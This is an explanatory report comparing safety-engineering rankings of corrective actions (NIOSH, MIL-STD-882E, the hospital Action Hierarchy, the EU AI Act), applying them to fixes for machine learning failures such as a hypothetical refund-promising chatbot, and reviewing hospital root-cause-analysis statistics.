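# Weak corrective actions after root-cause analysis of machine learning failures

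## How do safety engineers rank corrective actions?

Root-cause analysis is an investigation into the underlying causes of a failure. Hospitals carry one out after a patient is harmed, and developers of machine learning systems (software whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data) do much the same after a model goes wrong in use. The investigation should lead to a corrective action, which is a change the organisation makes to keep the failure from happening again. For a model, that may mean more training, different data, a new line in its instructions or a filter on its outputs.

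Safety engineers grade corrective actions from strong to weak. The grades come from factories, weapons programmes and hospitals, and predate current machine learning systems. The claim that corrective actions after machine learning failures are mostly weak needs testing, which requires a clear understanding of the grades.

*RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), published by the National Patient Safety Foundation, a US non-profit, describes in detail what a medical investigation should deliver. The expert panel that wrote it was concerned that hospitals completed their analyses and then had the same or similar events again. The panel also disliked the term "root cause analysis", because "root cause" suggests a single cause when there are usually several, and "analysis" leaves out the action that should follow. They renamed the process "root cause analysis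 and action", or RCA2, pronounced "RCA squared".

### What an investigation produces

In a fictitious worked example from the Foundation, an outpatient brings his oxygen cylinder into the magnet room of an MRI scanner, and the magnet pulls the cylinder into its bore, the tunnel in which patients lie. The technician hits the emergency shutdown, which cuts the power and vents the liquid helium that cools the magnet. Neither the patient nor the technician is hurt. The magnet has superficial damage and is out of use for five days until a contractor can replace the helium.

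The hospital first decides whether the event needs a full review by scoring its severity and probability on a grid. For severity, it uses the worse of what happened and what could plausibly have happened. The actual damage was moderate, but a cylinder to the head would probably have killed someone, so staff rate the severity as catastrophic. They estimate that metal objects get into the room once every two to five years. Together, those ratings give a 3, the highest score on the grid, which always triggers a review. The Foundation wants hospitals to treat close calls this seriously because they occur 10 to 300 times as often as the harmful events they could have become.

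Staff look after the patient, make the room safe and set the equipment aside for the investigators before any review begins. An interim action is a temporary measure that limits harm until a lasting corrective action is in place. In the MRI example, the shutdown happened to serve as an interim action, because no cylinder could fly into the magnet during the five days it was off. Once the contractor has refilled the helium, the hospital faces the same risk as it did the day before the event, unless it has also taken a corrective action. How long a measure lasts is separate from how strong it is. Switching the magnet off is about as strong as a measure can be, but it is still only an interim action if the hospital plans to switch it on again.

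The review should start within 72 hours and finish within 30 to 45 days. A team of four to six people, none of them involved in the event, reconstructs what happened, compares it with what should have happened and writes a statement of each contributing cause, with evidence. The Foundation does not accept the popular answer "human error" as a root cause, because a slip by a well-trained and well-meaning person shows that the setting allows such slips. Retraining the MRI technician might make a repeat less likely on that technician's shifts, but it would not reduce the risk when a colleague is on shift.

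From the causes the team moves to actions, which the Foundation calls the most important step. The rankings come in here.

### The five levels of the hierarchy of controls

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research institute within the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ranks workplace safety measures in a five-level *Hierarchy of Controls*, which employers should work through from the top down.

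Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, as when a printer switches from solvent-based to plant-based inks, though CDC warns that the replacement may carry its own risks. Engineering controls leave the hazard in place but keep it away from people with barriers, ventilation or modified machines. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on who may enter an area. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves, hard hats and respirators, ranks last.

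In the MRI suite, elimination could mean piping oxygen to an outlet beside the scanner, so that no patient needs a cylinder. Substitution could mean using aluminium cylinders, which a magnet does not attract. A door that unlocks only when a metal detector finds no metal would be an engineering control, and training staff to ask every patient about metal would be an administrative control. Protective equipment would do little to protect someone from a steel cylinder pulled toward the magnet.

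CDC ranks elimination, substitution and engineering controls highest because they work "without significant human interaction". Administrative controls and protective equipment take continuing effort from workers and supervisors, and a respirator protects only the person who wears it properly every time. Employers must still provide protective equipment while better controls are being developed, and where no better control reduces exposure enough. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, uses the same five levels, and OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control* adds permanence to the criteria by recommending that employers choose the most feasible, effective and permanent controls.

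According to CDC, elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to bring into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. This matters for corrective actions because they come after a failure, when the process already exists. Investigators may also never consider elimination or substitution. The trade magazine Safety+Health describes a minor injury at a sampling station, where the investigation covered training, protective equipment and the details of the station but may not have considered whether the worker needed to take the sample at all.

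### The order of precedence in MIL-STD-882E

Engineers who design weapons and other defence systems for the United States work from a similar list. In the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, it has the name "system safety design order of precedence", and its five steps run in order of decreasing effectiveness:

1. Eliminate the hazard by selecting a design or material that removes it altogether.
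2. Where that is not feasible, alter the design so that a mishap becomes less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as an interlock that actively interrupts the sequence leading to the mishap.
4. Add warning devices that alert people to the hazard.
5. Fall back on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The Department of Defense says designers should avoid relying on the fifth step (signs, procedures, training and protective equipment) alone for hazards in the two worst severity classes, which cover death, permanent disability and losses of $1 million or more. The flying cylinder could kill, so an MRI department that followed this standard should not rely on training alone.

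The lowest of the standard's six probability levels, "eliminated", means that the mishap cannot occur. Engineers may record that training has made a mishap rarer, but no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can move a hazard to that level. They must also check, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, that each measure is in place and works.

The standard treats software separately, for a reason that also applies to learned systems. The Department of Defense considers it difficult at best to estimate the probability that a single software function will fail, and does not accept historical data as a basis for the estimate. Engineers therefore combine the severity of the possible mishap with how much control the software has over hardware. Software that acts on its own, with no chance for anyone or anything else to detect the fault and step in, gets the most demanding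 analysis and testing, while software that only informs an operator gets less. The scheme sets the level of scrutiny rather than ranking corrective actions, but it implies that a designer can make a software failure matter less by reducing the software's authority, without improving the software.

GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a revision of the 2012 text as the current edition. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to defence procurement, programmes must apply the same process to the hazards of autonomy and artificial intelligence.

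### The three grades of the Action Hierarchy

The terms "strong", "intermediate" and "weak" come from the Action Hierarchy, a ranking used in hospital safety. The National Center for Patient Safety, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, modelled it on the NIOSH levels in 2001. The National Patient Safety Foundation reprinted it in its guidance, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement circulates it as a one-page sheet, the *Action Hierarchy Tool*.

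Stronger actions include replacing a revolving door with a sliding one to keep patients from falling, buying tubing that fits only the correct socket (engineers call this a forcing function), removing unnecessary steps from a process, and using one model of medication pump throughout the hospital. Intermediate actions include checklists, extra staff at busy times, quiet rooms for programming pumps, and software changes such as computer alerts when two drugs interact. Weaker actions include warning labels, new policies, double checks, and ordinary training.

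The ranking depends only on how much an action relies on people remembering to perform a task correctly. Some distinctions are narrow. Having a second nurse look over a dose calculation is a double check, which is weak, but having two nurses calculate the dose independently is redundancy, which is intermediate. This is presumably because the second nurse hasn't seen the first one's answer. Training is weak unless it takes place in a simulator with periodic refreshers and observation, which makes it intermediate. Other placements are harder to defend. An audible alarm is weak and a computer alert about drug interactions is intermediate, although both achieve nothing if people ignore them. "Tangible involvement by leadership" ranks as strong even though it removes no hazard by itself.

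The table takes five illustrative remedies for the MRI room and places them in each ranking.

| Remedy | Hierarchy of controls | MIL-STD-882E | Action Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe oxygen to the scanner so that no cylinder comes in | Elimination | Eliminate by design | Stronger |
| Replace steel cylinders with aluminium ones | Substitution | Eliminate by choice of material | Stronger |
| Keep the door locked until a metal detector reads clear | Engineering control | Engineered feature | Stronger |
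| Sound an alarm when the detector finds metal | Not listed by CDC | Warning device | Weaker |
| Train staff to ask about metal | Administrative control | Procedures and training | Weaker |

The rankings agree that an action is stronger when it removes the hazard, or people's exposure to it, and does not depend on someone performing correctly each time. Depending on a device also makes an action weaker. The locked door depends on a detector that can break or miss a small object, whereas piped oxygen leaves no cylinder to detect. CDC and the Department of Defense account for this difference by ranking engineered safeguards below elimination. The Action Hierarchy does not, because its test concerns only human memory. This omission hardly matters for a revolving door, but it matters a lot when the action depends on an unreliable machine performing correctly each time.

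The grade of an action also depends on how broadly the team defines the hazard, and a team that defines it narrowly can easily claim elimination. Piped oxygen eliminates the danger from oxygen cylinders but not from wheelchairs, tools or floor polishers. The Foundation's own probability estimate for the example covers any magnetic object that someone brings into the room. By that definition, the hospital has removed only one source of the hazard.

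CDC ranks corrective actions by "general effectiveness", which doesn't establish whether a particular strong action will work better than a particular weak one, or how well the grades predict results.

### What the guidance asks of an investigation

In its RCA2 guidance, the National Patient Safety Foundation asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action "for each RCA2 review", however many causes the review finds. People often quote the guidance as demanding one for every cause, but that stricter version comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. Its 2016 adaptation, *Development of Strong Corrective Actions*, changes the wording to "for each root cause identified".

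The difference affects what readers can conclude from a count of weak actions. Suppose the MRI review finds four causes, and the team recommends one locking door and seven memos and training sessions. The review passes the Foundation's test, but it fails the Joint Commission's unless the door addresses all four causes. The Foundation suggests that hospital leaders track both the share of reviews with at least one stronger or intermediate action and the share of all actions in those two grades. If every review at a hospital looked like this one, the first figure would be 100 per cent and the second 12.5 per cent. Seven of every eight actions would be weak, even though every review met the Foundation's guidance.

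Both documents allow weaker actions. A team may recommend them until a stronger action is ready, and staff often need training and written policy to know what their employer expects. The Foundation objects to using them alone, because staff turn over and people forget. It lists a review that yields no stronger or intermediate action as a warning sign that the process is failing.

Every action also needs at least one measure, with a date and a named individual, rather than a committee, responsible for it. A process measure confirms that the hospital carried out the action, while an outcome measure shows whether the action worked. The Foundation gives the example of new technology meant to get staff to use hand gel. A process measure might be 95 per cent compliance across 100 patient encounters observed over seven days. An outcome measure might be a 20 per cent fall in the infections that staff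 pass on, which takes longer to collect. Since a process measure "may be something as simple as documenting that the action was implemented", a hospital can meet the minimum for a single action without learning whether it prevented anything, though the Foundation advises a mix of the two across a review. Effectiveness is even harder to check for rare events. If metal gets into the MRI room once every two to five years, a year without an incident after the new door is installed is weak evidence that the door works.

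The Foundation tells teams to recommend the most effective actions they can think of, without censoring themselves. Senior management then decides whether the benefit is worth the cost. If it rejects an action, it should record the reason so that the team can devise a replacement.

### The same order in European law

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to follow a version of this order. These systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 9*, providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then apply mitigation and control measures to the risks they cannot eliminate. Finally, they must give deployers (the organisations that use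 the system) information and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be one the provider can judge acceptable.

The order broadly matches the military one but is coarser at the top. Elimination and reduction share the first step, so a design change that makes a failure somewhat rarer ranks equally with one that makes it impossible. Providers must continue risk management throughout the system's life and evaluate risks revealed by monitoring after sale.

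None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act just before then. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duty now applies from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields, such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

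According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with separate treatment for systems that public authorities use. If an older system fails in 2029, a thorough redesign could therefore bring the whole system under those rules, while a smaller fix could leave it outside them.

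## Where do retraining, new data, prompt changes and filters rank?

The rankings include none of the usual fixes for machine learning systems, so anyone grading a prompt change or a filter has to work by analogy. Safety specialists do this with other hazards. Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, treats the NIOSH pyramid as one version of a flexible idea that people can adapt to a particular workplace's hazards.

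In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a customer-service chatbot that uses a large language model, a program that has learned to write text from huge amounts of existing text. The chatbot occasionally promises a customer a refund that the shop doesn't give.

The shop could retrain the model, usually on corrected versions of the bad conversations, to change its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It could collect more data about refunds, though this does nothing until someone trains the model on it. A prompt patch would add "Never promise refunds" to the instructions the model receives before each conversation. A filter is a separate check that blocks or alters replies without changing the model. Staff could approve every reply, or engineers could bring back last month's version.

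The remaining options change the system around the model. The shop could redesign the chatbot so that it can only display the official refund page, not write refund terms itself. It could replace the learned component (the part whose behaviour comes from training) with a menu of fixed rules. It could narrow the deployment scope (the places, times, users and tasks for which the system may operate). It could also switch the chatbot off permanently.

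### Ten fixes on two scales

The table below grades each fix in two ways, both by analogy. The medical grades follow the wording of the Action Hierarchy as literally as possible. The last column ranks each fix, as system-safety engineers do, by whether it removes the hazard or only makes the failure rarer.

| Fix | What it changes | What it leaves in place | What must still work every time | Medical grade | System-safety rank |
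|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's parameters | A learned component with the same authority | The new model, on every input | Intermediate | Low |
| Adding data | What the model can learn from | The same, even after retraining | The new model, on cases unlike the added ones | Intermediate | Low |
| Prompt patch | The standing instructions | The model and its parameters | The model's compliance with the instruction | Intermediate | Low |
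| Filter | Which inputs or outputs get through | The model's tendency to fail | The filter, on every failure | Intermediate | Middle for a fixed rule, low for a learned filter |
| Human review | Who has the final say | The model's error rate | The reviewer's attention | Weaker, or intermediate if independent | Low |
| Rollback | Which version runs | The older version's faults | The older version | Intermediate | High if the update caused the fault, otherwise low |
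| Redesign around the model | What a wrong output can cause | The wrong outputs | The limit on the model's authority | Stronger | Middle to high |
| Fixed rules | The component that decides | The task and its own hazards | The rules, in every case they cover | Intermediate | High |
| Narrower scope | Where and for whom the system runs | The failure rate inside the scope | The boundary | Stronger if software enforces it, weaker if it is only a policy | High outside the boundary, none inside |
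| Withdrawal | Whether the system runs at all | The task, which someone else must do | Whatever takes over the task | Stronger | Highest |

Human review can receive either of two grades in the medical ranking, depending on how it is done. An employee who reads the chatbot's draft and clicks "approve" is only double-checking, whereas one who works out the answer before seeing the draft provides redundancy. Few shops would buy a chatbot if employees still had to answer every question themselves. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, repeats other researchers' warning that human oversight can turn into rubber-stamping, with front-line staff blamed for failures they could hardly control. Speed makes this problem worse, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists among its hazards a system that operates faster than its overseers can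 detect a problem and step in.

A filter resembles the guard on a machine. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how machinery designers use inherently safe design first, then protective mechanisms, then warnings. If a protective mechanism is software, designers must also apply a functional safety standard to it, because it can malfunction. A filter that is itself a trained classifier therefore uses a second learned component, which can also fail, to check the first.

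Using several filters may help, and *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) suggests combining different kinds as a layered defence against data theft. How much they help depends on how different they are. If two filters each miss one bad reply in ten, and their misses are independent, one bad reply in a hundred gets past both. If both miss the same replies, one in ten still gets through.

Rollback works when a change caused the failure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) describes an error that arose because the code for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) was incompatible with the code that runs the model. Engineers fixed it by returning users in certain regions to an earlier version of the code that runs the model. If the shop's chatbot was already promising refunds before last month's update, undoing that update won't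 stop it. Rollback may also be impossible, since other parts of a system can come to depend on the new version.

The grade can also depend on who enforces a restriction. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a taxonomy of real responses to AI incidents, groups disabling a feature, withdrawing a service and promising not to use AI for a task in one subcategory. These actions are far apart on the safety rankings, because withdrawal removes the system, whereas a promise is a policy that people have to keep.

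### Is a software change intermediate or weak?

The *Action Hierarchy Tool* and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide* both list "software enhancements, modifications" as intermediate actions. Retraining, prompt patches and filters all modify software, so on a literal reading they are intermediate. The entry for "training" among the weaker actions refers to showing staff how to use equipment, so it doesn't cover retraining a model.

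The claim that weak actions predominate after machine learning failures depends heavily on how software changes are ranked. If they all count as intermediate, the claim is false almost by definition, because a developer who edits one line of a prompt has met the National Patient Safety Foundation's request for at least one stronger or intermediate action. Ranking retraining and prompt patches as weak makes the claim much easier to support without examining any more failures.

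The literal reading is doubtful, though. The tool's one example, the drug-interaction alert, is normally a fixed rule. A pharmacist can enter two drugs that interact and see whether the alert appears, and the same pair should produce the same alert next year. A line in a chatbot's prompt gives no comparable assurance. The category is also too broad to be much use here, because replacing the whole chatbot with a menu of fixed rules is also a software modification and would get the same grade as the prompt patch. BSI's *Medical devices guidance on the application of ISO 14971* doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers the risks of machine learning in devices but excludes large language models and generative AI.

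A developer could even rank retraining above intermediate by calling it a design change that makes a mishap less likely. The US military's order of precedence places such changes second, and the EU's AI Act places them first.

Retraining ranks much lower from a system-safety perspective. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, builds his chapter on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who spent decades studying accidents in software-controlled systems. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that, in the worst environmental conditions, will lead to an accident. Engineers should design such states out. Dobbe points out that training can never guarantee that a system avoids them, because it only makes good outputs more probable. He concludes that developers should expect models to fail and should judge a system by the safeguards that take over when they do.

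He doesn't grade retraining himself. Its low rank in the table follows from his argument that the hazardous state is still reachable after retraining, and that the component that led to it is still there and still uncertain.

Dobbe's main example is the crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the control system had not been designed to identify a crossing lorry and could not do so. They also found that the design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods. Dobbe sees two acceptable remedies for the vision system. Tesla could rebuild it so that it detects predictable situations such as a crossing lorry, or restrict it to situations in which its errors cannot create a hazard. The first remedy changes the learned component, so even on his reading a model change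 is acceptable if it *ensures* detection. Adding a few thousand pictures of lorries would not meet that condition unless someone could show that they were enough to ensure detection.

Dobbe's discussion of predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will occur, shows how new data can do harm. If officers already make more arrests in over-policed neighbourhoods, retraining on arrest records feeds that bias back into the model, and no repair inside the model prevents this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that risk can arise even when every component behaves as intended.

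The two readings correspond roughly to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system theoretic process analysis (STPA). Rismani, Shelby and colleagues showed both methods to 30 people who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). In FMEA, analysts score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the scores. Suppose the shop gives the refund failure 8, 5 and 4, for a product of 160. If retraining cuts the likelihood score to 2, the product falls to 64, and retraining looks like a good fix. STPA, which Leveson developed, uses no likelihood scores. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, then look for control actions that would be unsafe. If the retrained chatbot is still allowed to write its own refund terms, its place on that map hasn't changed.

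Rismani and colleagues report that engineers in the same interviews often preferred fine-tuning, new training datasets, and blocklists or filters, while ethicists, social scientists and designers stressed changes to the user experience, policy, transparency and education. Policy and education rank no higher than retraining, so the second group wasn't simply choosing stronger actions. Only two of the 30 interviewees had engineering jobs, and the findings are stated preferences rather than counts of what companies did. The interviewees also had no clear guidelines for deciding which mitigations must happen and which can wait.

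Other writers on machine learning safety are more open to changes to the model. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies four engineering safety strategies to the field. The first is inherently safe design, which *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) defines as excluding a hazard instead of controlling it. Varshney's equivalent is a model that people can interpret and that relies on real causes. Switching to such a model is a much bigger change than retraining the old one on more examples, and it may reduce accuracy.

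*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) lists restricting operation to specific scenarios alongside better criteria for training data and a different model architecture, and calls for evidence that the chosen measure works. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards from insufficient performance or an incomplete specification, puts system modification and functional restrictions under separate headings among its measures. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) comes closest to stating a preference. It reports that industrial standards suggest limiting where critical machine learning functions may operate, because conventional safety standards don't apply directly to learned algorithms.

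### Verification and the next model version

Much of the disagreement goes away if the developer can say, for a particular fix, whether anyone can verify its effect before release and whether it will still work when a new model replaces the current one.

Fixed rules do well on the first question. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) contrasts conventional software, whose behaviour engineers can verify because it works as designed, with statistical machine learning, where they must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. The shop should test a retrained chatbot on 500 refund conversations, since AHRQ wants every solution tested or simulated before full use where feasible. But the shop then learns only how the chatbot handles conversations like those 500. If a rule lets the chatbot display only the text of the refund page, an engineer can inspect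 the rule and know every refund term a customer could see.

Retraining changes the parameters of one model, so if the shop moves to a newer model from its supplier, the correction is lost unless someone repeats the training and the tests. A prompt patch is easy to carry over, but the new model may follow it less reliably. A filter also stays in place, but people may wrongly assume it still works. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* counts a mismatch between safeguards and the deployed model's actual capabilities as a hazard. For instance, a filter that searches for the word "refund" will miss replies from a new model that tends to write "we'll send your money back".

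Prompt patches and ordinary retraining both do badly on these two questions, which supports the system-safety reading for both. A fixed-rule filter can deserve its intermediate grade, and the refund-page rule arguably deserves a better one because it removes the chatbot's authority to write terms. A learned filter belongs with retraining, so knowing that a fix is software isn't enough to grade it.

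### A patch against a restriction, in invented numbers

A corrective action with a low grade can still have a large effect. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the shop's chatbot has 100,000 conversations about refunds in a year and makes a false promise in 1 of every 1,000, which is 100 failures.

A patch, whether to the prompt or to the model, removes 80 per cent of the failures and leaves 20. Alternatively, the shop restricts the chatbot to customers who bought from one product category, which its order database records, and sends everyone else to staff. This removes 95 per cent of the conversations, and 5 failures remain. With both measures, only 1 remains. The general formula is:

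failures left = conversations × failure rate × (1 − share of conversations removed) × (1 − share of failures the patch removes)

The shop estimated from tests that its patch removes 80 per cent of failures, but the true figure could be almost anything. The next table varies that figure and keeps everything else fixed.

| True effect of the patch | Failures with the patch alone | Failures with the restriction alone | Failures with both |
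|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 75 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |

The patch alone could leave anywhere from 5 to 100 failures, and it has to remove 95 per cent of failures to equal the restriction. The restriction's result doesn't depend on the estimate of how well the patch works. If the shop uses both, it has no more than 5 failures even if the patch is useless. A new model version can have a similar effect to a bad estimate. If the patch works as hoped for six months and then a new model undoes it, the year ends with 60 failures (10 in the first half and 50 in the second).

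The restriction depends on a different assumption, that failures are spread evenly across conversations. If the shop keeps an unusually confusing product category, where the chatbot fails once in 250 conversations, 20 failures remain among the 5,000 conversations and the restriction does no better than the patch. Within days, the shop can count how many conversations the restriction removes, but checking the patch means waiting for rare failures.

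The restriction also doesn't make the chatbot more reliable. A customer who still reaches it faces the same 1-in-1,000 risk, while a working patch would cut that risk to 1 in 5,000. Staff now handle the other 95,000 conversations, and they can make mistakes too. If they make the same false promise once in 2,500 conversations, they add 38 failures and bring the total to 43, more than twice as many as the patch would have left. The shop needs to know how often its staff make false refund promises before it can call the restriction the stronger action.

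## Which corrective actions follow failures in practice?

Researchers have graded thousands of hospital recommendations with the Action Hierarchy, so medicine is the best place to check whether weak actions are the most common after a failure. The large counts of responses to AI failures come from news coverage, and researchers sorted those responses by type rather than strength.

### What hospital investigations recommend

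*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) covers 300 investigation reports from 56 Australian health services. The reports dated from 2022 and 2023 and concerned incidents in the highest harm category, with equal numbers from New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland. Of the 1,006 recommendations in the reports, the researchers graded 43 per cent as weak, 51 per cent as intermediate ("medium" in the paper) and 6 per cent as strong.

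These are percentages of grades, not recommendations. The researchers graded each measure in a recommendation separately, so a recommendation to change a form and train staff to use it would receive two grades. In total, the 1,006 recommendations received 1,314 grades.

On this count, weak actions are common but not a majority. That result depends on how policy changes are graded. The most frequent type of recommendation, with 250 grades, was to review or improve an existing policy or guideline. Bowditch and colleagues counted it as intermediate, although the Action Hierarchy lists a new policy as a weaker action. A revised policy seems to rely on staff memory as much as a new one does. If those 250 grades are counted as weak, 62 per cent of all grades are weak and 32 per cent are intermediate.

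Up to 228 of these 300 investigations (76 per cent) would still pass the National Patient Safety Foundation's test of one stronger or intermediate action per review. At least 72 would fail, because 42 made no recommendations and 30 made only weak ones. Only 61 investigations (20 per cent) recommended a strong action.

Corrective actions in Hong Kong were skewed much more heavily towards weak ones. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) graded all 760 recommendations from 214 investigations at the city's public hospitals between October 2016 and September 2018. They rated 82 per cent as weak, 15 per cent as intermediate and 2 per cent as strong. Training and education made up 61 per cent. Another 14 per cent were for further study, which changes nothing by itself. They also counted policy revisions as intermediate, but there were only 39, so the weak majority doesn't depend on that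 choice.

Differences in grading probably explain little of the gap between the two places, since Kwok and colleagues borrowed some of their categories from an earlier Australian study. In that study, *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018) assessed investigations in Victoria from 2010 to 2015 and found 48 per cent of 1,137 recommendations weak, 44 per cent intermediate and 8 per cent strong. The Hong Kong hospitals recommended training far more often. Their incidents also differed, as nearly two-thirds were medication errors that could have killed or permanently harmed a patient.

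*Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* (2024) provides a fourth count, from one US academic medical centre. It covers 67 safety events discussed at the centre's review meeting in 2020 and 2021, and the 148 corrective actions that resulted. The table compares the four counts.

| Study | Where and when | What the researchers graded | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | Victoria, 2010–2015 | 1,137 recommendations | 48% | 44% | 8% |
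| Kwok and colleagues | Hong Kong, 2016–2018 | 760 recommendations | 82% | 15% | 2% |
| *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* | One US centre, 2020–2021 | 148 actions, 13 of them too unclear to grade | 56.8% | 24.3% | 10.1% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | Three Australian states, 2022–2023 | 1,314 measures in 1,006 recommendations | 43% | 51% | 6% |

Strong actions are rare in every row. A wider review of the literature, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, puts them at less than 7 per cent. The share of weak actions varies from 43 to 82 per cent, so the medical evidence supports the claim that strong actions are rare much more strongly than the claim that most actions are weak.

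Some recommendations are too vague to grade. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* found that most proposals were weak or vague, or named no specific action. Grading also involves judgement. In Hong Kong, two reviewers independently graded every recommendation, with a kappa of about 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the 2025 Australian study, a single researcher graded each report and took doubtful cases to a weekly meeting.

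### From recommendation to completed action

The US centre tracked its 148 recommended actions through 2023 and found that staff completed stronger actions less often. They completed 97.6 per cent of the weak actions, 80.6 per cent of the intermediate ones and 73.3 per cent of the strong ones.

Staff finished 82 of 84 weak actions, 29 of 36 intermediate ones and 11 of 15 strong ones. Leaving out the 13 ungraded actions, weak ones made up 62 per cent of the actions planned and 67 per cent of those finished. The share of strong actions fell from 11 to 9 per cent. Counting only recommendations therefore understates how much weak actions predominate in practice, though the difference at this hospital was modest. Only four strong actions were left unfinished, which is too few to say much about other hospitals, and some of them may have needed more time.

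### Do the grades predict success?

These percentages describe the kind of action and don't measure whether it worked. Hibbert and colleagues say they aimed to assess "perceived" effectiveness, and Kwok and colleagues note that they did not review outcomes. If strong actions do not prevent more failures than weak ones, a low share of strong actions matters little.

The best support for the ranking comes from workplaces. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) combined 100 studies of 120 safety measures. Every study tracked injuries or a close proxy. Engineering controls, which here included elimination and substitution, reduced injuries more than other approaches. They worked best when nobody at the workplace had to decide to use them. For example, a guard built into a saw by the manufacturer has this advantage over one that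 a worker must fit before each cut. Safety training was ineffective on its own, although the reviewers stress that it has a role alongside other measures.

This evidence supports the top of the ranking better than the middle. The reviewers found limited or insufficient evidence on administrative controls, as they did on safety campaigns and training. But whether weak actions are a majority in the Australian figures depends on where the line between intermediate and weak is drawn. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, the searches ended in July 2015, and the reviewers could not check whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

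The evidence from hospitals is less direct. Kellogg and colleagues, in *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), reviewed 302 investigations from eight years at a US academic medical centre. The investigations produced 731 solutions, most commonly training, process changes and reinforcement of existing policy. The same types of serious events, such as surgical sponges left inside patients, kept happening despite repeated investigations.

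Weak actions could explain this, but there are other possible explanations. Staff may not have carried out the solutions, or investigators may have misidentified the causes. A hospital that performs thousands of operations could also halve its rate of sponges left in patients and still have another case the next year. To test the grades, researchers would need to compare how often failures return after strong and weak actions.

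A medical laboratory made a small comparison of this kind, and its results don't match the Action Hierarchy, which ranks training as weak and software changes as intermediate. *The 'Double Helix' model of quality monitoring* covers corrective actions that the laboratory took after assessors found departures from its quality standard. The laboratory counted an action as effective if the same problem did not recur. For problems that outside assessors found, the success rate was 94.7 per cent for training, 91.3 per cent for changes to documents and 71.4 per cent for changes to the laboratory's information system.

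The data are too sparse and inconsistent to show that training works better than software changes. The software figure is 5 successes out of 7, and one more would have raised it from 71 to 86 per cent. The training figure is reported as 94.7 per cent of 67 actions, but no whole number of successes out of 67 gives that rate, so either the rate or the count must be wrong. The laboratory may also have used training for easy problems and software changes for harder ones.

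### Objections to ranking actions at all

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, studied teams at four British hospitals who looked for hazards before anyone was hurt and planned 42 measures against them. On the NIOSH hierarchy of controls, 35 of the measures were administrative controls, which rank as weak, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. Investigations after incidents produce much the same mix. Liberati and colleagues doubt that the hierarchy suits hospitals and suspect that it is at least partly to blame for the low rankings, though hospitals may be bad at designing safety measures.

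They object that its categories are too coarse, since "training" covers both a lecture and an immersive group simulation, which can have very different effects. The Action Hierarchy partly meets this objection by ranking simulation above ordinary training. It would also rate some of the 35 "weak" measures higher. Three of them standardised a process, which Kwok and colleagues' version counts as strong, and three improved communication, which it counts as intermediate. The 83 per cent of measures rated weak here is not directly comparable with the Australian or US figures because the scales differ.

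Liberati and colleagues also argue that a measure has to fit the hazard. If clinicians don't know how to perform a procedure, teaching them may do more good than any piece of equipment. They are right, but measures that all address the same cause can still be ranked. An investigator has to find the right cause first, because a high grade doesn't make up for addressing the wrong one.

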